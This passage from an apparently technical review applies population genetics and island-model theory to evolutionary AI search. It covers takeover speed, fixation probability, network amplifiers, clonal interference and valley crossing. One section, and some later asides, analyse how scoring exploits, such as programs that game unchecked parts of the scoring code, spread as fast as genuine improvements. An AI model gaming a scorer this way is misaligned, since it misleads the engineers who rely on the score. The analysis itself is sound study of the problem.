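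When exchange is very frequent, the extra selection can make a variant spread faster through a divided population than through a single pool. Suppose the four connected subpopulations of eight exchange their best members after every selection step instead of every tenth. After the first step, the home subpopulation has two copies of the variant and each of the others receives one, for a total of five. The total rises to 22 after the second step and reaches all 32 members after the third, whereas the single pool needs six steps. The variant spreads faster in the divided population because each exchange replaces a further 12 members according to score. If migrants and the members they replace were chosen at random, the variant could not spread faster there on average. A divided population is therefore reliably slower than a fully mixed one only when exchange is infrequent or adds little selection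 of its own.

Engineers sometimes report superlinear speedups, in which, say, eight processors finish a search more than eight times as fast as one. In an example from Cantú-Paz, a divided and an undivided algorithm used the same number of members and reached the same solution, but the divided one achieved a superlinear speedup because its migration policy added selection. Stricter selection in the undivided algorithm might have eliminated this advantage. *CUCo* and *CodeEvolve* both send their best programs, so their exchanges should add selection too, although this is an inference from theory and not a measurement.

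### From spreading a solution to finding the next one

A search has to discover improvements as well as spread them, so *General Upper Bounds on the Running Time of Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (Lässig and Sudholt, 2012) adds new variation back and examines how many steps connected subpopulations need to reach the best possible score.

They divide the search into levels by score. Let *s* now be the chance that one subpopulation at the current level finds something better in one step. Alone, it takes 1/*s* steps on average to improve. If *N* subpopulations all hold the current best solution, the average time until one of them improves on it falls to about 1/(*Ns*) steps, but the solution has to reach them first.

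A ring starts to help long before takeover is complete. After *k* steps, the solution has reached about *k*/τ subpopulations, and together they have made about *k*²/(2τ) attempts to improve it. An improvement becomes likely after about 1/*s* attempts, when *k* is near √(2τ/*s*). On a grid, the solution spreads in two directions and attempts accumulate faster, so an improvement becomes likely sooner.

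Mambrini and Sudholt (2015), in *Design and Analysis of Schemes for Adapting Migration Intervals*, give versions of these bounds that include the migration interval. For a climb with *m* levels, the expected number of steps is at most

- 3√τ Σ 1/√sᵢ + (1/N) Σ 1/sᵢ for a one-way ring, and
- mτ + m + (1/N) Σ 1/sᵢ for full connection.

The last term is the same in both and describes search work shared equally among *N* subpopulations. The earlier terms describe the time it takes to spread each improvement.

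Suppose a search needs 100 improvements, each with a one-in-10,000 chance per step. One subpopulation would need about a million steps. For 100 subpopulations that exchange every ten steps, the upper bound is about 105,000 steps if they are connected in a ring and 11,000 if they are fully connected. If each improvement were 10,000 times rarer, the ring's bound would be only about 9% higher than the bound for full connection, because nearly all the time would be spent finding improvements rather than spreading them. Since these are upper bounds, the actual difference between the two arrangements may not be the same.

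Full connection also requires far more communication. *On the Impact of the Migration Topology on the Island Model* (Ruciński, Izzo and Biscani, 2010) gives a count of 1,047,552 one-way links among 1,024 fully connected subpopulations. A hypercube, in which each subpopulation has ten neighbors and is at most ten migrations from any other, has 10,240. The paper also reports an earlier proof by Cantú-Paz that, under certain assumptions, full connection is the best choice if communication adds no overhead. According to *Towards Novel Migration Topologies for Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms* (Biełaszek, Gulyas and Byrski), designers usually choose full connection, a ring, or a torus, which is a grid whose opposite edges join.

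Frahnow and Kötzing (2018) point out in *Ring Migration Topology Helps Bypassing Local Optima* that rapid spread reduces diversity, which a search may need to get past a local optimum. The bounds above do not capture this drawback.

Mambrini and Sudholt propose reducing communication by varying the interval between exchanges. In one of their schemes, a subpopulation keeps doubling its interval until it finds a better solution. It then sends that solution to its neighbors at once and resets its interval to one step. A neighbor that improves by receiving the solution does the same, so the improvement spreads through the network at nearly the fastest possible rate. On standard test problems, the upper bounds for these schemes match or beat those for the best fixed interval.

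### Real improvements and scoring exploits spread alike

These formulas give the same spreading time however a variant earned its high score. In the 50-point problem, the winning program might use a better way to place links, or it might exploit the scoring code by putting triangles where the code does not check for them. Either program would fill the single pool in six steps, the four connected subpopulations in 14 and the one-way ring in 34. For AI systems, this conclusion comes from the arithmetic of copying, not from experiments, but it holds wherever the exploit gives a lasting lead and copies inherit it. An adaptive scheme like the one above would treat an exploit as an improvement and speed up its spread.

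The size of a variant's lead affects how fast it spreads only under some selection rules. Tournaments, rank selection and quarter-for-quarter replacement use only the order of the scores, so an exploit that adds a thousand points spreads no faster than a real improvement that adds one. Proportionate selection copies members in proportion to their scores, so a variant with a large lead spreads much faster. Suppose 199 members of a pool of 200 share the same score. According to Goldberg and Deb's equations, a newcomer that scores 50% higher takes over in about 26 steps, while one that scores 1% higher needs more than 1,000. Proportionate selection could therefore spread exploits much faster than real improvements, since an exploit can raise the score by far more.

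The calculation can fail if the first copy disappears by bad luck before it multiplies, a risk that the probability of fixation accounts for. It can also fail if the variant loses its lead, for instance because engineers repair the scoring code or because the variant enters a subpopulation with different scoring. Otherwise, the connections between subpopulations affect good and bad variants alike, so isolation would confine the exploit, or a real improvement, to eight of the 32 programs.

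## How the network of connections changes a variant's chance of taking over

The takeover times above apply only when the first copy of a high-scoring variant survives long enough to multiply, and it is often lost by chance before then. The connections between subpopulations can raise or lower this risk, but networks that improve a variant's chance of taking over usually make the takeover slower.

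### Most improvements disappear

The geneticist R. A. Fisher first calculated the risk that a new gene variant disappears by chance. *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth, 2022) explains that Fisher let each carrier of the variant have a random number of offspring, with an average of 1 + *s*. Here *s* is the variant's advantage over the other members, which average one offspring each because the population stays the same size. If the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare independent events, a single carrier leaves no offspring with probability e^(−(1+s)). A variant with one carrier and a 10% advantage therefore has a 33% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

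J. B. S. Haldane later worked out the chance of surviving for good. Call it π. A lineage dies out only if the lineages of all its first carrier's offspring die out, which gives

π = 1 − e^(−(1+s)π).

When *s* is small, the solution is close to 2*s*, so a variant with a 1% advantage survives about 2% of the time. With a 10% advantage, about four in five still disappear, however large the population is. The risk of loss falls quickly as the variant multiplies, because all of its lineages would have to fail. A variant with a 10% advantage and ten copies has about an 86% chance of surviving. In a large population, a beneficial variant that survives this early stage almost always reaches fixation, so its fixation probability is also about 2*s*.

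The factor of two depends on how random the copying is. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the general form as 2*s*/ρ², where ρ² is the variance in the number of offspring, so an improvement is more likely to survive when copying is less random. If tournaments of two refill the whole population at each step, the best member receives two copies on average, an advantage of 100%. That is too large for the 2*s* approximation, but the equation for π still works and gives a survival chance of about 80%. Quarter-for-quarter replacement removes the risk of chance loss for a variant with a lasting lead, since the top members keep their places. Noisy scores bring the risk back, because one bad measurement can drop the best member into the bottom quarter.

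### When the network makes no difference

In the 1970s, Takeo Maruyama proved that dividing a population need not change a variant's fixation probability, which is its chance of taking over. For this to hold, according to *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations* (Abbara and Bitbol, 2023), migration must be symmetric enough to leave the variant's overall share of the population unchanged. Such migration moves copies between subpopulations without adding or removing any on average, so a rare variant is as likely to take over as it would be in an undivided population.

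In Abbara and Bitbol's version of symmetric migration, each subpopulation only has to receive as many migrants in total as it sends, so a one-way ring counts as symmetric. If random migrants replace random residents, a new variant would have the same chance of taking over four subpopulations of eight in such a ring as it would in one pool of 32, though it would take much longer.

Sending the best member to replace the worst resident adds selection, which breaks the condition for Maruyama's result and should improve a high-scoring variant's chance of fixation. The result also fails if whole subpopulations can die out or if the variant's advantage varies from place to place. Varying advantage lowers the average chance of fixation, as Weissman and Barton (2012) show in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*.

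### Networks that amplify selection

Evolutionary graph theory studies networks that don't treat every position alike. In its basic form, each node holds one individual. At every step, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a neighbor. For a variant whose fitness is *r* times that of the others, *Construction of arbitrarily strong amplifiers of natural selection using evolutionary graph theory* gives the fixation probability in a well-mixed population of *N* as

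(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N),

which is close to 1 − 1/*r* when *N* is large. With a 10% advantage this is 9%, about half of Haldane's value, because offspring numbers vary more in this process.

In a star network, individuals occupy a central hub and outer nodes, or leaves, that connect only to the hub. According to *Fast and strong amplifiers of natural selection*, the chance of fixation rises to about 1 − 1/*r*², or 17% for the same variant. To spread from one leaf to another, the variant must first place an offspring in the hub, and that offspring must then reproduce before a rival from another leaf replaces it. The variant's advantage helps at both steps, which is why *r* is squared. Biologists call such a network an amplifier of selection because it makes beneficial variants more likely to reach fixation and harmful ones less likely. A suppressor of selection does the opposite. With more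 elaborate amplifiers, the chance of fixation approaches certainty as the population grows, however small the variant's advantage.

Amplification slows fixation. In a population of *N* individuals, a variant takes on the order of *N* log *N* generations to take over a star, compared with log *N* for a well-mixed population. Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2019) proved in *Population structure determines the tradeoff between fixation probability and fixation time* that no amplifier can reach fixation faster than a well-mixed population as populations become very large. They also designed networks that raise the fixation probability substantially with only a small delay.

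The star's effect also depends on whether birth or death comes first and on where new variants appear. If a random individual dies first and its neighbors then compete to fill the gap, the star suppresses selection instead of amplifying it. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* notes that the star stops amplifying selection if new variants are more likely to appear in the hub. That is a natural assumption when variants arise during copying, since most copies on a star land in the hub.

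### Frequent, unbalanced migration suppresses selection

Abbara and Bitbol dropped the strict order of births and deaths and put a whole subpopulation on each node. In each cycle, the subpopulations grow for a time *t*, and the variant grows 1 + *s* times as fast as the rest. Each subpopulation then starts its next cycle from a random sample of about *K* members, some of them from its neighbors. The variant's advantage per cycle is *st*, and its chance of fixation in a well-mixed population is about 2*st*. Many AI systems also alternate between selection within subpopulations and exchange between them, so this model probably resembles them more closely than models that replace one member at a time.

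When migration is frequent, Abbara and Bitbol proved, no network gives a beneficial variant that starts in a random place a better chance than a well-mixed population. Networks with balanced migration match the well-mixed value, and all others fall below it. For a star of *D* subpopulations, let α be the rate of migration from a leaf to the hub divided by the rate from the hub to a leaf. With frequent migration and a small advantage, the average chance of fixation works out at

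2st × [1 + (D − 1)α]² / (D[1 + (D − 1)α²]).

With one hub, four leaves and α = 1/4, a variant's average chance of taking over is 64% of the well-mixed value. The hub sends out more than it takes in, so a variant that starts there has 1.6 times the well-mixed chance, while one that starts in a leaf has only 0.4 times. The average falls because four of the five starting places are leaves. A variant's success therefore depends partly on where it starts, and less on its quality than in a well-mixed population.

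Frequent unbalanced migration also makes a variant take over or die out sooner. The variant either grows fast enough to escape early loss or disappears quickly. Abbara, Pagani and colleagues (2024), in *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs*, simulated an extreme case with five subpopulations of 100, in which the hub sent migrants to each leaf at ten times the rate at which it received them. The variant had a 1% advantage per cycle and filled one subpopulation at the start.

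| Network | Where the variant started | Chance of fixation |
|---|---|---:|
| Fully connected | Any subpopulation | 86% |
| Star | Hub | 96% |
| Star | Leaf | 23% |
| Star | Random subpopulation | 38% |

The star network cut the average chance of fixation by more than half compared with the fully connected network. But when a variant began in the hub and reached fixation, it did so faster, taking 151 cycles on average compared with 451 in the fully connected network.

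In Abbara and Bitbol's model, a star can still amplify selection under narrow conditions. Migration must be so rare that a variant fills one subpopulation before any member leaves, more migrants must flow into the hub than out of it, and the variant's advantage must be around 1/*K*, where *K* is the subpopulation size (0.1% for 1,000 members). *Fixation probabilities in network structured meta-populations* finds instead that a star of subpopulations amplifies selection even when migration is frequent. The results probably differ because the second model ties migration to individual births and deaths, as the original graph theory does.

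### One resistant mutant on a star

*Experimental evidence that network topology can accelerate the spread of beneficial mutations* (Chakraborty, Nemzer and Kassen, 2023) tested these ideas in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The researchers grew it in groups of four wells, comparing a star network with one in which all four wells exchanged cells equally. They called the second network well-mixed, although its cells were still divided into subpopulations. A low dose of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin gave a resistant mutant an advantage of about 20%. At the start, one leaf well contained one resistant cell for every 1,000 ordinary ones. Each day the researchers mixed some cells between wells and moved a sample from each well into fresh medium.

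Over five or six days, or 35 to 40 generations, the network's effect on the mutant's spread depended on the migration rate. At 20% and 30%, the mutant spread more slowly through the star than through the other network. At 1% and 10%, the two networks did not differ detectably. At 0.01% and below, the mutant at first spread modestly faster through the star, but this lead had gone by the fifth or sixth day.

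The researchers attribute the star's lead to a lower risk of early loss. When migration is slow, the mutant becomes common in the well where it started before many cells leave. The migrants then gather in the hub, where they are less likely to die out by chance than if they had scattered across three wells. Consistent with this explanation, the mutant tended to reach the hub before it reached the other leaves at low migration rates. The star's lead was also larger in smaller populations, where chance matters more, and lasted about 30 generations.

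Abbara and colleagues argue that the experiment could not show amplification in the sense of a higher fixation probability, because it began with about 10,000 resistant cells. For *n* initial copies in a large population, the chance of fixation is about 1 − e^(−2nst), which here is practically 1 on any connected network. Their simulations of the experiment also failed to reproduce the faster spread on the star at low migration rates, which suggests that something outside the model caused it. Possible reasons they list for the experiment's large fluctuations include differences in antibiotic concentration and the difficulty of diluting cells consistently. The experiment is therefore evidence about the speed of spread in one setup, and the cause of the faster spread is disputed. Abbara and colleagues calculate that 16 replicates per network would be enough to detect suppression in the extreme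 case in the table, though each could run for hundreds of cycles.

### When improvements compete

The 2023 experiment followed a single introduced mutant. In longer runs, beneficial variants keep arising in different members of the population. Suppose one program finds a better way to link the outer points of a figure and another finds a better way to link the inner ones. If nothing combines the two, whichever program spreads drives out the other, along with the other's improvement. This competition between beneficial variants in separate lineages is called clonal interference.

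In microbes, mutations commonly spread and then decline. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* followed mutations through three evolution experiments. Of those it identified, 63% became rarer after reaching a peak, and more than half of these had disappeared by the end. *Fluctuation theorems and exact multi-allele fixation probabilities* (2026) calculates the odds that a single new variant takes over when it arises among several established lineages. These odds worsen as the rival lineages become fitter, so a large advantage over the original population does not guarantee success.

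Whether improvements compete depends on how often they arise compared with how long they take to spread. If each of *N* members produces improvements at a rate λ, the population produces λ*N* per step, and each one that succeeds needs about (ln *N*)/*s* steps to take over. Improvements spread one at a time if

λN ln N / s

is well below 1, a condition of the kind that *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* derives. Evolution then spends most of its time waiting for the next improvement. When the quantity is large, several improvements are usually spreading at once. Many microbial experiments are in this second regime, according to *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution*.

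### A hundred generations of open-ended evolution

In *Accelerated evolution in networked metapopulations of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Chakraborty, Kassen and Desai (2026) asked whether a star still helps when mutations can arise anywhere and compete. They again compared a four-well star with a fully connected network, but started every well from a single strain and let it evolve for about 100 generations with ciprofloxacin. In the star, three times as many cells moved into the hub as out of it. They tested each network at two population sizes, about 10 million and 100,000 cells per milliliter after each transfer, and two migration rates, with eight replicates of each combination, for 64 sets of wells in all.

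In the small populations, the stars adapted up to 1.5 times as fast. The difference was statistically significant for the bacteria's final density (p < 0.01) but fell just short of significance for growth rate (p = 0.06). In the large populations, the network had no detectable effect on either measure. Migration rate had no detectable effect at either population size.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose two causes. Rare beneficial mutants may be less likely to die out by chance when the star concentrates them in the hub. They may also face less clonal interference because leaves don't exchange cells directly. The evidence for reduced interference is weak. In the 24 sets they sequenced, stars had fewer mutations present at once than fully connected networks, as expected, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The difference between large and small populations was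 not significant either (p = 0.09).

Other measurements fit the general picture better. Small stars contained more mutants with large benefits than small fully connected networks did, and the same genes mutated repeatedly in separate small stars. Both findings would follow if the best mutations survived more reliably in small stars. They do not show how much each of the two proposed causes contributes, and the researchers call for more work on this. Neither standard theory predicted the result. Classical population genetics predicts that the well-mixed population will adapt fastest, and graph theory predicts that the star will take much longer to reach fixation.

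The result is also unusual among experiments. Chakraborty and colleagues cite six earlier papers in which dividing microbial populations slowed adaptation, and one exception, which the researchers attributed to the divided population's ability to find better solutions on a landscape with many local optima. Most of the earlier populations were very large. In a large population, beneficial mutations arise often enough that losing some by chance matters little, but slower spread still delays adaptation and gives competing mutations more time to appear. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* describes simulations in which spatial structure increased clonal interference for this reason. Those simulations compared structured populations with well-mixed ones, so they don't directly contradict the proposal that a star has less interference than a fully connected network, but they do show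 that division alone cannot be expected to reduce interference.

### Which regime do populations of models resemble?

Populations of models are tiny by comparison, often with between eight and 64 members. Their small size may mean that improvements arrive one at a time, but size alone doesn't determine this, because selection is strong and the rate of improvement can be high. The following points are inferred from the theory, since none of these biological studies measured AI systems.

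Suppose a population of 32 programs receives eight new edits at each step and a takeover lasts six steps, so the system tries 48 edits during one takeover. If one edit in 1,000 beats the current best program, the expected number of new improvements during a takeover is about 0.05, and they will rarely compete. If one in 20 does, the expected number is 2.4, and competition between improvements, called clonal interference, becomes routine. In a program search, clonal interference probably becomes rarer as easy improvements run out. It is likely to stay more common in population-based training, because gradient descent improves every network between selection steps. Jaderberg and colleagues' family trees, in which several lineages lasted a long time before one took over, are consistent with this.

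Bacteria in these experiments could not readily combine improvements from separate lineages, but program search and model merging may be able to do so through recombination. Weissman and Barton found that when interference is strong, the pace of adaptation depends mainly on how fast recombination brings improvements together and only weakly on how many new improvements arise. Where recombination works well, clonal interference should therefore slow adaptation less in populations of models than in bacteria.

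The 2026 result on small populations connected in a star is a poor guide to choosing a topology for AI systems. The "small" populations had about 100,000 cells per milliliter, and the star's proposed benefit comes largely from protecting rare variants from being lost by chance. If scores are reliable, a system that always keeps its top members already has that protection, so replacing full connection with a star would mostly add delay. A star might help more where scores are noisy, as in the language-model training by Xu and colleagues, but that would need a direct test.

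For the same reason, a suppressing network could give only limited protection against scoring exploits. An exploit with a large, consistent lead is unlikely to be lost early on any network. A weaker exploit would be easier to lose, but it may get many chances, because the same language model often writes the edits in every subpopulation and can find the same trick repeatedly. If each appearance has a 20% chance of leading to fixation, ten independent appearances give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds. Halving the chance per appearance lowers this only to 65%. Suppression would also hold back small genuine improvements and give traits that lower the score a better chance of taking over.

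## When separate search followed by exchange finds better solutions

So far, slow spread has mostly been a disadvantage, since it delays good variants as well as bad ones. It helps when copies of the current best member would otherwise crowd out a member that scores lower now but could lead to something better. How often that happens depends on how the score changes from one variant to the next.

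### Peaks, valleys and plateaus

Biologists picture possible variants as positions on a fitness landscape, where height is a variant's score and neighbors differ by one small change. Local optima are the peaks, and *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes valleys as steps that reduce the score. A landscape with many peaks and valleys is called rugged. On a plateau, many neighboring variants have the same score, so selection doesn't favor any of them.

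Valleys exist because changes interact. In the 50-point problem, suppose a program scores 130. One edit makes it place the points symmetrically, which lowers its score by ten links, to 120. A second edit uses the symmetry to add 25 links, but does nothing useful without the first. Together, the edits give 145, but if most of the population scores 130, selection will probably drop the program with only the first edit before the second appears.

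On a smooth landscape with a single peak, every uphill path leads to that peak. Searching in several directions at once therefore gains nothing, and a population that spreads improvements faster will always be ahead.

### Wright's shifting balance and its critics

The geneticist Sewall Wright proposed in the early 1930s that divided populations could cross fitness valleys that stop large mixed ones. His shifting-balance theory has three phases. First, chance changes the genetic makeup of a small subpopulation enough to move it into a valley. Second, selection within that subpopulation moves it up a higher peak on the other side. Third, the subpopulation grows and sends out more migrants than the others, which pulls the other subpopulations toward the new peak.

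Jerry Coyne, Nicholas Barton and Michael Turelli criticized the theory in 1997. They accepted that the first two phases can occur, but argued that populations often move between peaks without chance playing a role. Their main theoretical objection was that in sexual species, mating hinders the spread of the new combination in the third phase. Migrants from the new peak mate with residents of the old one, and their offspring fall into the valley between the peaks. The three also found few observations in nature that the full theory explained better than ordinary selection in a large population, and no breeding experiments in which selection in divided populations achieved more than selection in one large population.

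Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight replied in 1998 that many species do live in small groups that die out and get replaced, as Wright's theory requires. They also argued that chance does more than push groups into valleys. When genes interact, random changes to some genes in a small group alter the effects of others, which can increase the variation that selection acts on. Coyne, Barton and Turelli maintained their position in 2000. The dispute was largely about how often the process happens in nature. An engineer can choose the group sizes and the exchange rate, and so needs to know whether the process can work at all, and with what settings.

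### A problem that needs both separation and exchange

Lässig and Sudholt answered that question for evolutionary algorithms by constructing a problem on which neither isolation nor full mixing works. Sudholt explains in the survey that candidates are strings of *n* ones and zeros, and the score is the number of identical digits at the start of the string. Both 111010 and 000110 score 3. A run of zeros adds to the score only up to a cap *z*, while a run of ones can keep adding to it. A search that builds a run of zeros does as well as any other until it reaches the cap, but can then improve only by changing all *z* zeros at once.

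The string consists of *b* blocks, and a block counts only once all earlier blocks contain only ones. A search therefore has to make the right choice *b* times in a row, with a chance of about one half each time.

A single mixed population of up to about *n*/log *n* members almost certainly fails. Copies of one choice take over before the scores show which choice was better, so the whole population makes the same choice at each block and eventually makes a wrong one. It then needs more than n^(z/3) steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of *n* when *z* grows with *n*. Isolated subpopulations fail because about half of those still on track go wrong at each block. Of 64 subpopulations, about 32 get the first block right, 16 get the first two right, and one gets the first six right. With ten blocks, all 64 get stuck in about 94% of runs.

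With suitable exchange, the same search almost certainly succeeds within about *n*² steps. Each part of the cycle has its own job:

- *Separate search* lets the subpopulations make different choices on the new block, so about half of them choose ones.
- *Migration* comes after the runs of zeros have hit their cap. The subpopulations that chose ones now score higher, and their copies replace the stuck ones.
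- *The next period of separation* restores variety. Migration has just given many subpopulations the same digits in the later blocks, and if nothing changed, they would all make the same choice next. Those digits do not affect the score yet, so random changes scramble them differently in each subpopulation before they matter.

The timing of migration therefore matters, because if it comes too early, a subpopulation with zeros may be slightly ahead and replace one with ones. The proof uses an interval of n^(5/3) steps, about the time it takes to fill one block, and schedules the first migration so that every migration falls roughly halfway through a block. By then the runs of zeros have reached their maximum length, a quarter of the block. The successful subpopulations lose half their number at each block. So that they can make up for this loss, the proof also requires every small set of subpopulations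 to have more than twice as many neighbors as members, which is not true of a ring.

The guarantee describes how running time grows with problem size, not what to expect from an ordinary run. Its conditions allow at most n^(1/6)/16 blocks in a string of n digits, so even one block requires about 17 million digits, and ten would require about 17 trillion.

### When full connection spreads the wrong choice

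Full connection works well on that problem, provided migration happens at the right moments. Frahnow and Kötzing designed another problem, FORK, on which a ring does better. The score of an *n*-bit string is its number of ones, with two exceptions. A string of *r* zeros followed by ones scores *n* + 1, and a string of ones followed by *r* zeros scores *n* + 2. With *n* = 6 and *r* = 2, the string 111111 scores 6, 001111 scores 7 and 111100 scores 8.

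Every search soon reaches the string of all ones or one of the two exceptions. From all ones, it must change exactly the right *r* digits at once to reach an exception, which takes about n^r steps. It is equally likely to find the best string or the second-best first. If it finds the second-best first, it gets stuck, because the best string differs from it in 2*r* digits and takes about n^(2r) steps to reach.

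The table gives the number of candidates scored until every subpopulation has the best string. The last column sets *n* = 100 and *r* = 3 and ignores constant factors.

| Arrangement | Growth of the running time | Example |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single search | n^(2r) | 10¹² |
| λ isolated subpopulations | at least λ n^(2r) log λ | more than 10¹² |
| Full connection, best settings | n^(1.5r) | 10⁹ |
| Ring with rare migration | at most n^r (log n)² | about 2 × 10⁷ |

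When all subpopulations are connected to each other, if one falls into the trap, the next migration puts all the others there too. Rarer migration gives them longer to find the best string first, but it also delays the spread of that string, and the best compromise gives a running time of n^(1.5r). In a ring, each migration spreads the trap only to adjacent subpopulations. Those farther away keep searching from the all-ones string, and when one finds the best string, its copies replace the trap as they spread around the ring. The ring's running time is close to n^r, which no method that learns about the problem only by scoring candidates can improve on by more than a constant factor.

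The ring's advantage over isolation depends on whether every subpopulation must find the best string or just one. If one is enough, isolated subpopulations do very well. With at least *r* log *n* of them, the chance that all fall into the trap is tiny, and the first success takes about n^r scored candidates in total. Frahnow and Kötzing required every subpopulation to succeed because real problems may contain a series of forks, and a search that loses half its subpopulations at each fork will run out of them. They left a full proof for such a series to later work.

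### Frequent exchange on a plateau

*Analysis of Speedups in Parallel Evolutionary Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization* (Lässig and Sudholt, 2011) gives a more natural example in which exchange can only do harm. The task is to trace a figure of eight without lifting the pen or repeating a line. The figure has *m* line segments, half in each loop, and each candidate lists them in some order. Its score is the number of segments at the start of the list that form an unbroken path. At each step, the search moves one segment to another place in the list and keeps the result unless it scores lower.

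When the path reaches the crossing, three segments can extend it. Two of them lead into the other loop, so the search has a two-thirds chance of going the right way, in which case it finishes in about *m*³ steps. If it goes the wrong way, it closes the first loop and gets stuck on a plateau, because the closed loop scores the same wherever it starts. The search then has to shift the starting point at random until that point is back at the crossing, which brings the total to about *m*⁴ steps.

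With μ subpopulations that exchange members no more than once every *m*³ steps, the expected time is at most of the order of

m³ + 3^(−μ) m⁴.

The second term covers the case in which every subpopulation goes the wrong way. For a figure with 1,000 segments, seven subpopulations make this term smaller than the first. With frequent exchange, the first subpopulation to pass the crossing has the longest path, and its copies replace all the others before they can take a direction independently. If it went the wrong way, they are all on the plateau. Under frequent exchange, even a very large number of subpopulations therefore reduces the time by no more than a factor of about log μ.

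The result for rare exchange also holds with no exchange at all, so the whole gain comes from separate search. A better way of making changes can matter more than either separate search or exchange. Lässig and Sudholt considered a search that adds segments only at the front of the path. This search could shift the loop in one direction without wandering, and it took about *m*² steps whether exchange was rare or frequent.

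### How much exchange helps a population cross a valley?

In these problems, separation helps a search avoid a trap. Wright proposed that it also helps a population cross a valley of lower scores. *Quantifying the role of population subdivision in evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2013) shows when this is true in a model with three types of member. The original type has a score of 1, the intermediate type 1 − δ and the final type 1 + *s*. Members reproduce by copying, without recombination, and subpopulations exchange randomly chosen members.

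A population can cross a fitness valley in two ways. In a small population, the intermediate type may take over by luck and then give rise to the final type. In a large population, the intermediate type almost never takes over, but the final type may arise within a short-lived minority of intermediates, which biologists call tunneling. The time tunneling takes is inversely proportional to population size, so ten small groups together would do no better than one group ten times as large. Dividing a population therefore speeds up the crossing substantially only if each subpopulation is small enough for the intermediate type to take over by luck.

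Exchange must also fall within a certain range. It must be rare enough that a subpopulation of intermediates produces the final type before better-scoring migrants replace it, and frequent enough that the final type spreads in less time than it took to arise. For fairly deep valleys, Bitbol and Schwab express these two limits as

(δe^(−Nδ)/s) D ln D ≪ m/(μd) ≪ ½(1 + s/δ).

*D* is the number of subpopulations and *N* the number of members in each. The middle term is the number of migrations per mutation, where *m* is the migration rate, μ the chance of mutation per division and *d* the rate at which members die and are replaced. The lower limit rises with *D* because the final type has to spread to more subpopulations. Dividing a population more finely can make crossing faster, but it also narrows the range of suitable exchange rates.

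In one set of simulations, seven subpopulations had about 320 members each. The intermediate type scored 0.6% below the original, and the final type scored 30% above it. The calculated range was about 0.06 to 21 migrations per mutation. Crossing from the original type to the final type was fastest at roughly one migration per mutation, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

| Population | Average time to cross |
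|---|---:|
| One isolated subpopulation | 3,280,000 |
| One undivided population of the same total size | 1,740,000 |
| Seven subpopulations with the best exchange rate | 502,000 |

The divided population crossed 3.47 times as fast as the undivided one. But seven isolated subpopulations would have produced their first crossing after roughly 470,000 time units, a seventh of the time a single subpopulation would take. Exchange spread the better type to the other six subpopulations, which would otherwise have had to cross by themselves. As in FORK, it did not speed up the first discovery of the better type.

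The model does not need some of Wright's more demanding assumptions, such as successful subpopulations growing and sending out more migrants. It does not answer the objection to his third phase, because its members do not mate, so migrants keep their combination of changes intact. The model is therefore a better guide to systems that copy whole programs than to sexual species or systems that rely heavily on recombination.

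A crossing can also remain impractically slow even when splitting the population speeds it up. For 100 wells of 50,000 *E. coli* bacteria, Bitbol and Schwab calculated that splitting could speed up a crossing by a factor of up to 290 when the final type has a 1% advantage. On a plateau, the speedup was about 18-fold, and the crossing still took about 130 million cell divisions.

### The tortoise and the hare

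A bacterial experiment published in 2015 looked for the pattern these theories predict. Populations of *E. coli* evolved with different amounts of migration between their parts, and their average fitness was tracked. On a smooth landscape, the population with more migration should stay ahead until both reach the same peak. On a rugged one, it might quickly climb a nearby peak and stop, while the population with less migration explores several peaks and eventually overtakes it. According to the BEACON Center, a research center for the study of evolution, work in a digital model first confirmed that such overtaking is a sign of a rugged landscape.

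The bacteria followed the pattern expected on a rugged landscape. Populations with less migration adapted more slowly at first but ended with higher average fitness. They also accumulated more mutations, which suggests that the higher peaks lay farther from the starting point. The experiment did not map the landscape, so its shape is inferred from the fact that these populations overtook the others. Most microbial experiments have instead found that dividing a population slows adaptation, as the previous section described. A short experiment could miss the benefit, since populations with less migration are behind at first even when they eventually reach higher fitness.

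Other work supports part of this explanation but also shows that small populations have a disadvantage. Rozen, Habets and colleagues (2008), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, let 24 small and six large populations of *E. coli* evolve for 500 generations without exchange. The small populations, about a fiftieth the size of the large ones, differed more from one another in how far they adapted. Without such differences, exchange would have no better result to spread. But *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* examined eight experimentally measured landscapes and found that larger populations generally reached higher fitness early on. An intermediate size clearly did best in only two. Small subpopulations therefore tend to do worse individually, and the gain has to come from having several and spreading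 the best result.

Schulz, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, began by making all 1,024 combinations of mutations at ten sites in an antibody against the virus that causes COVID-19. They displayed the variants on the surface of yeast cells and sorted the cells by fluorescence to find which variants folded stably. The resulting fitness landscape had several peaks, and the variant at the highest peak carried eight of the ten mutations.

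The researchers then simulated evolution on this landscape, with members either fully mixed or arranged in a ring with migration only to nearby positions. A run succeeded if the best variant reached a chosen share of the population before any local optimum did. Limited migration strongly raised the success rate when that share was intermediate. In mixed populations, successful runs usually went around the lower peaks, and runs that climbed one tended to stay there. With limited migration, the most common successful paths went over a lower peak and on to the highest. On a smooth landscape, limited migration only reduced success.

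Ruggedness alone did not produce such a large benefit. Schulz and colleagues also generated 50 artificial landscapes with the same number of peaks as the antibody landscape and the same distance from the starting point to the highest peak. Only half of these allowed any success, and limited migration helped much less on average. Unlike them, the antibody landscape had one site whose mutation changed the effects of mutations at nearly all the other sites and steered populations toward the highest peak.

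### Conditions for a benefit

The choice between one pool and several connected ones depends first on whether the search gets stuck. If longer runs of the single pool keep improving, dividing it will mostly slow the search. If separate runs stop at very different scores, the fitness landscape probably has several peaks, and separate search is likely to help.

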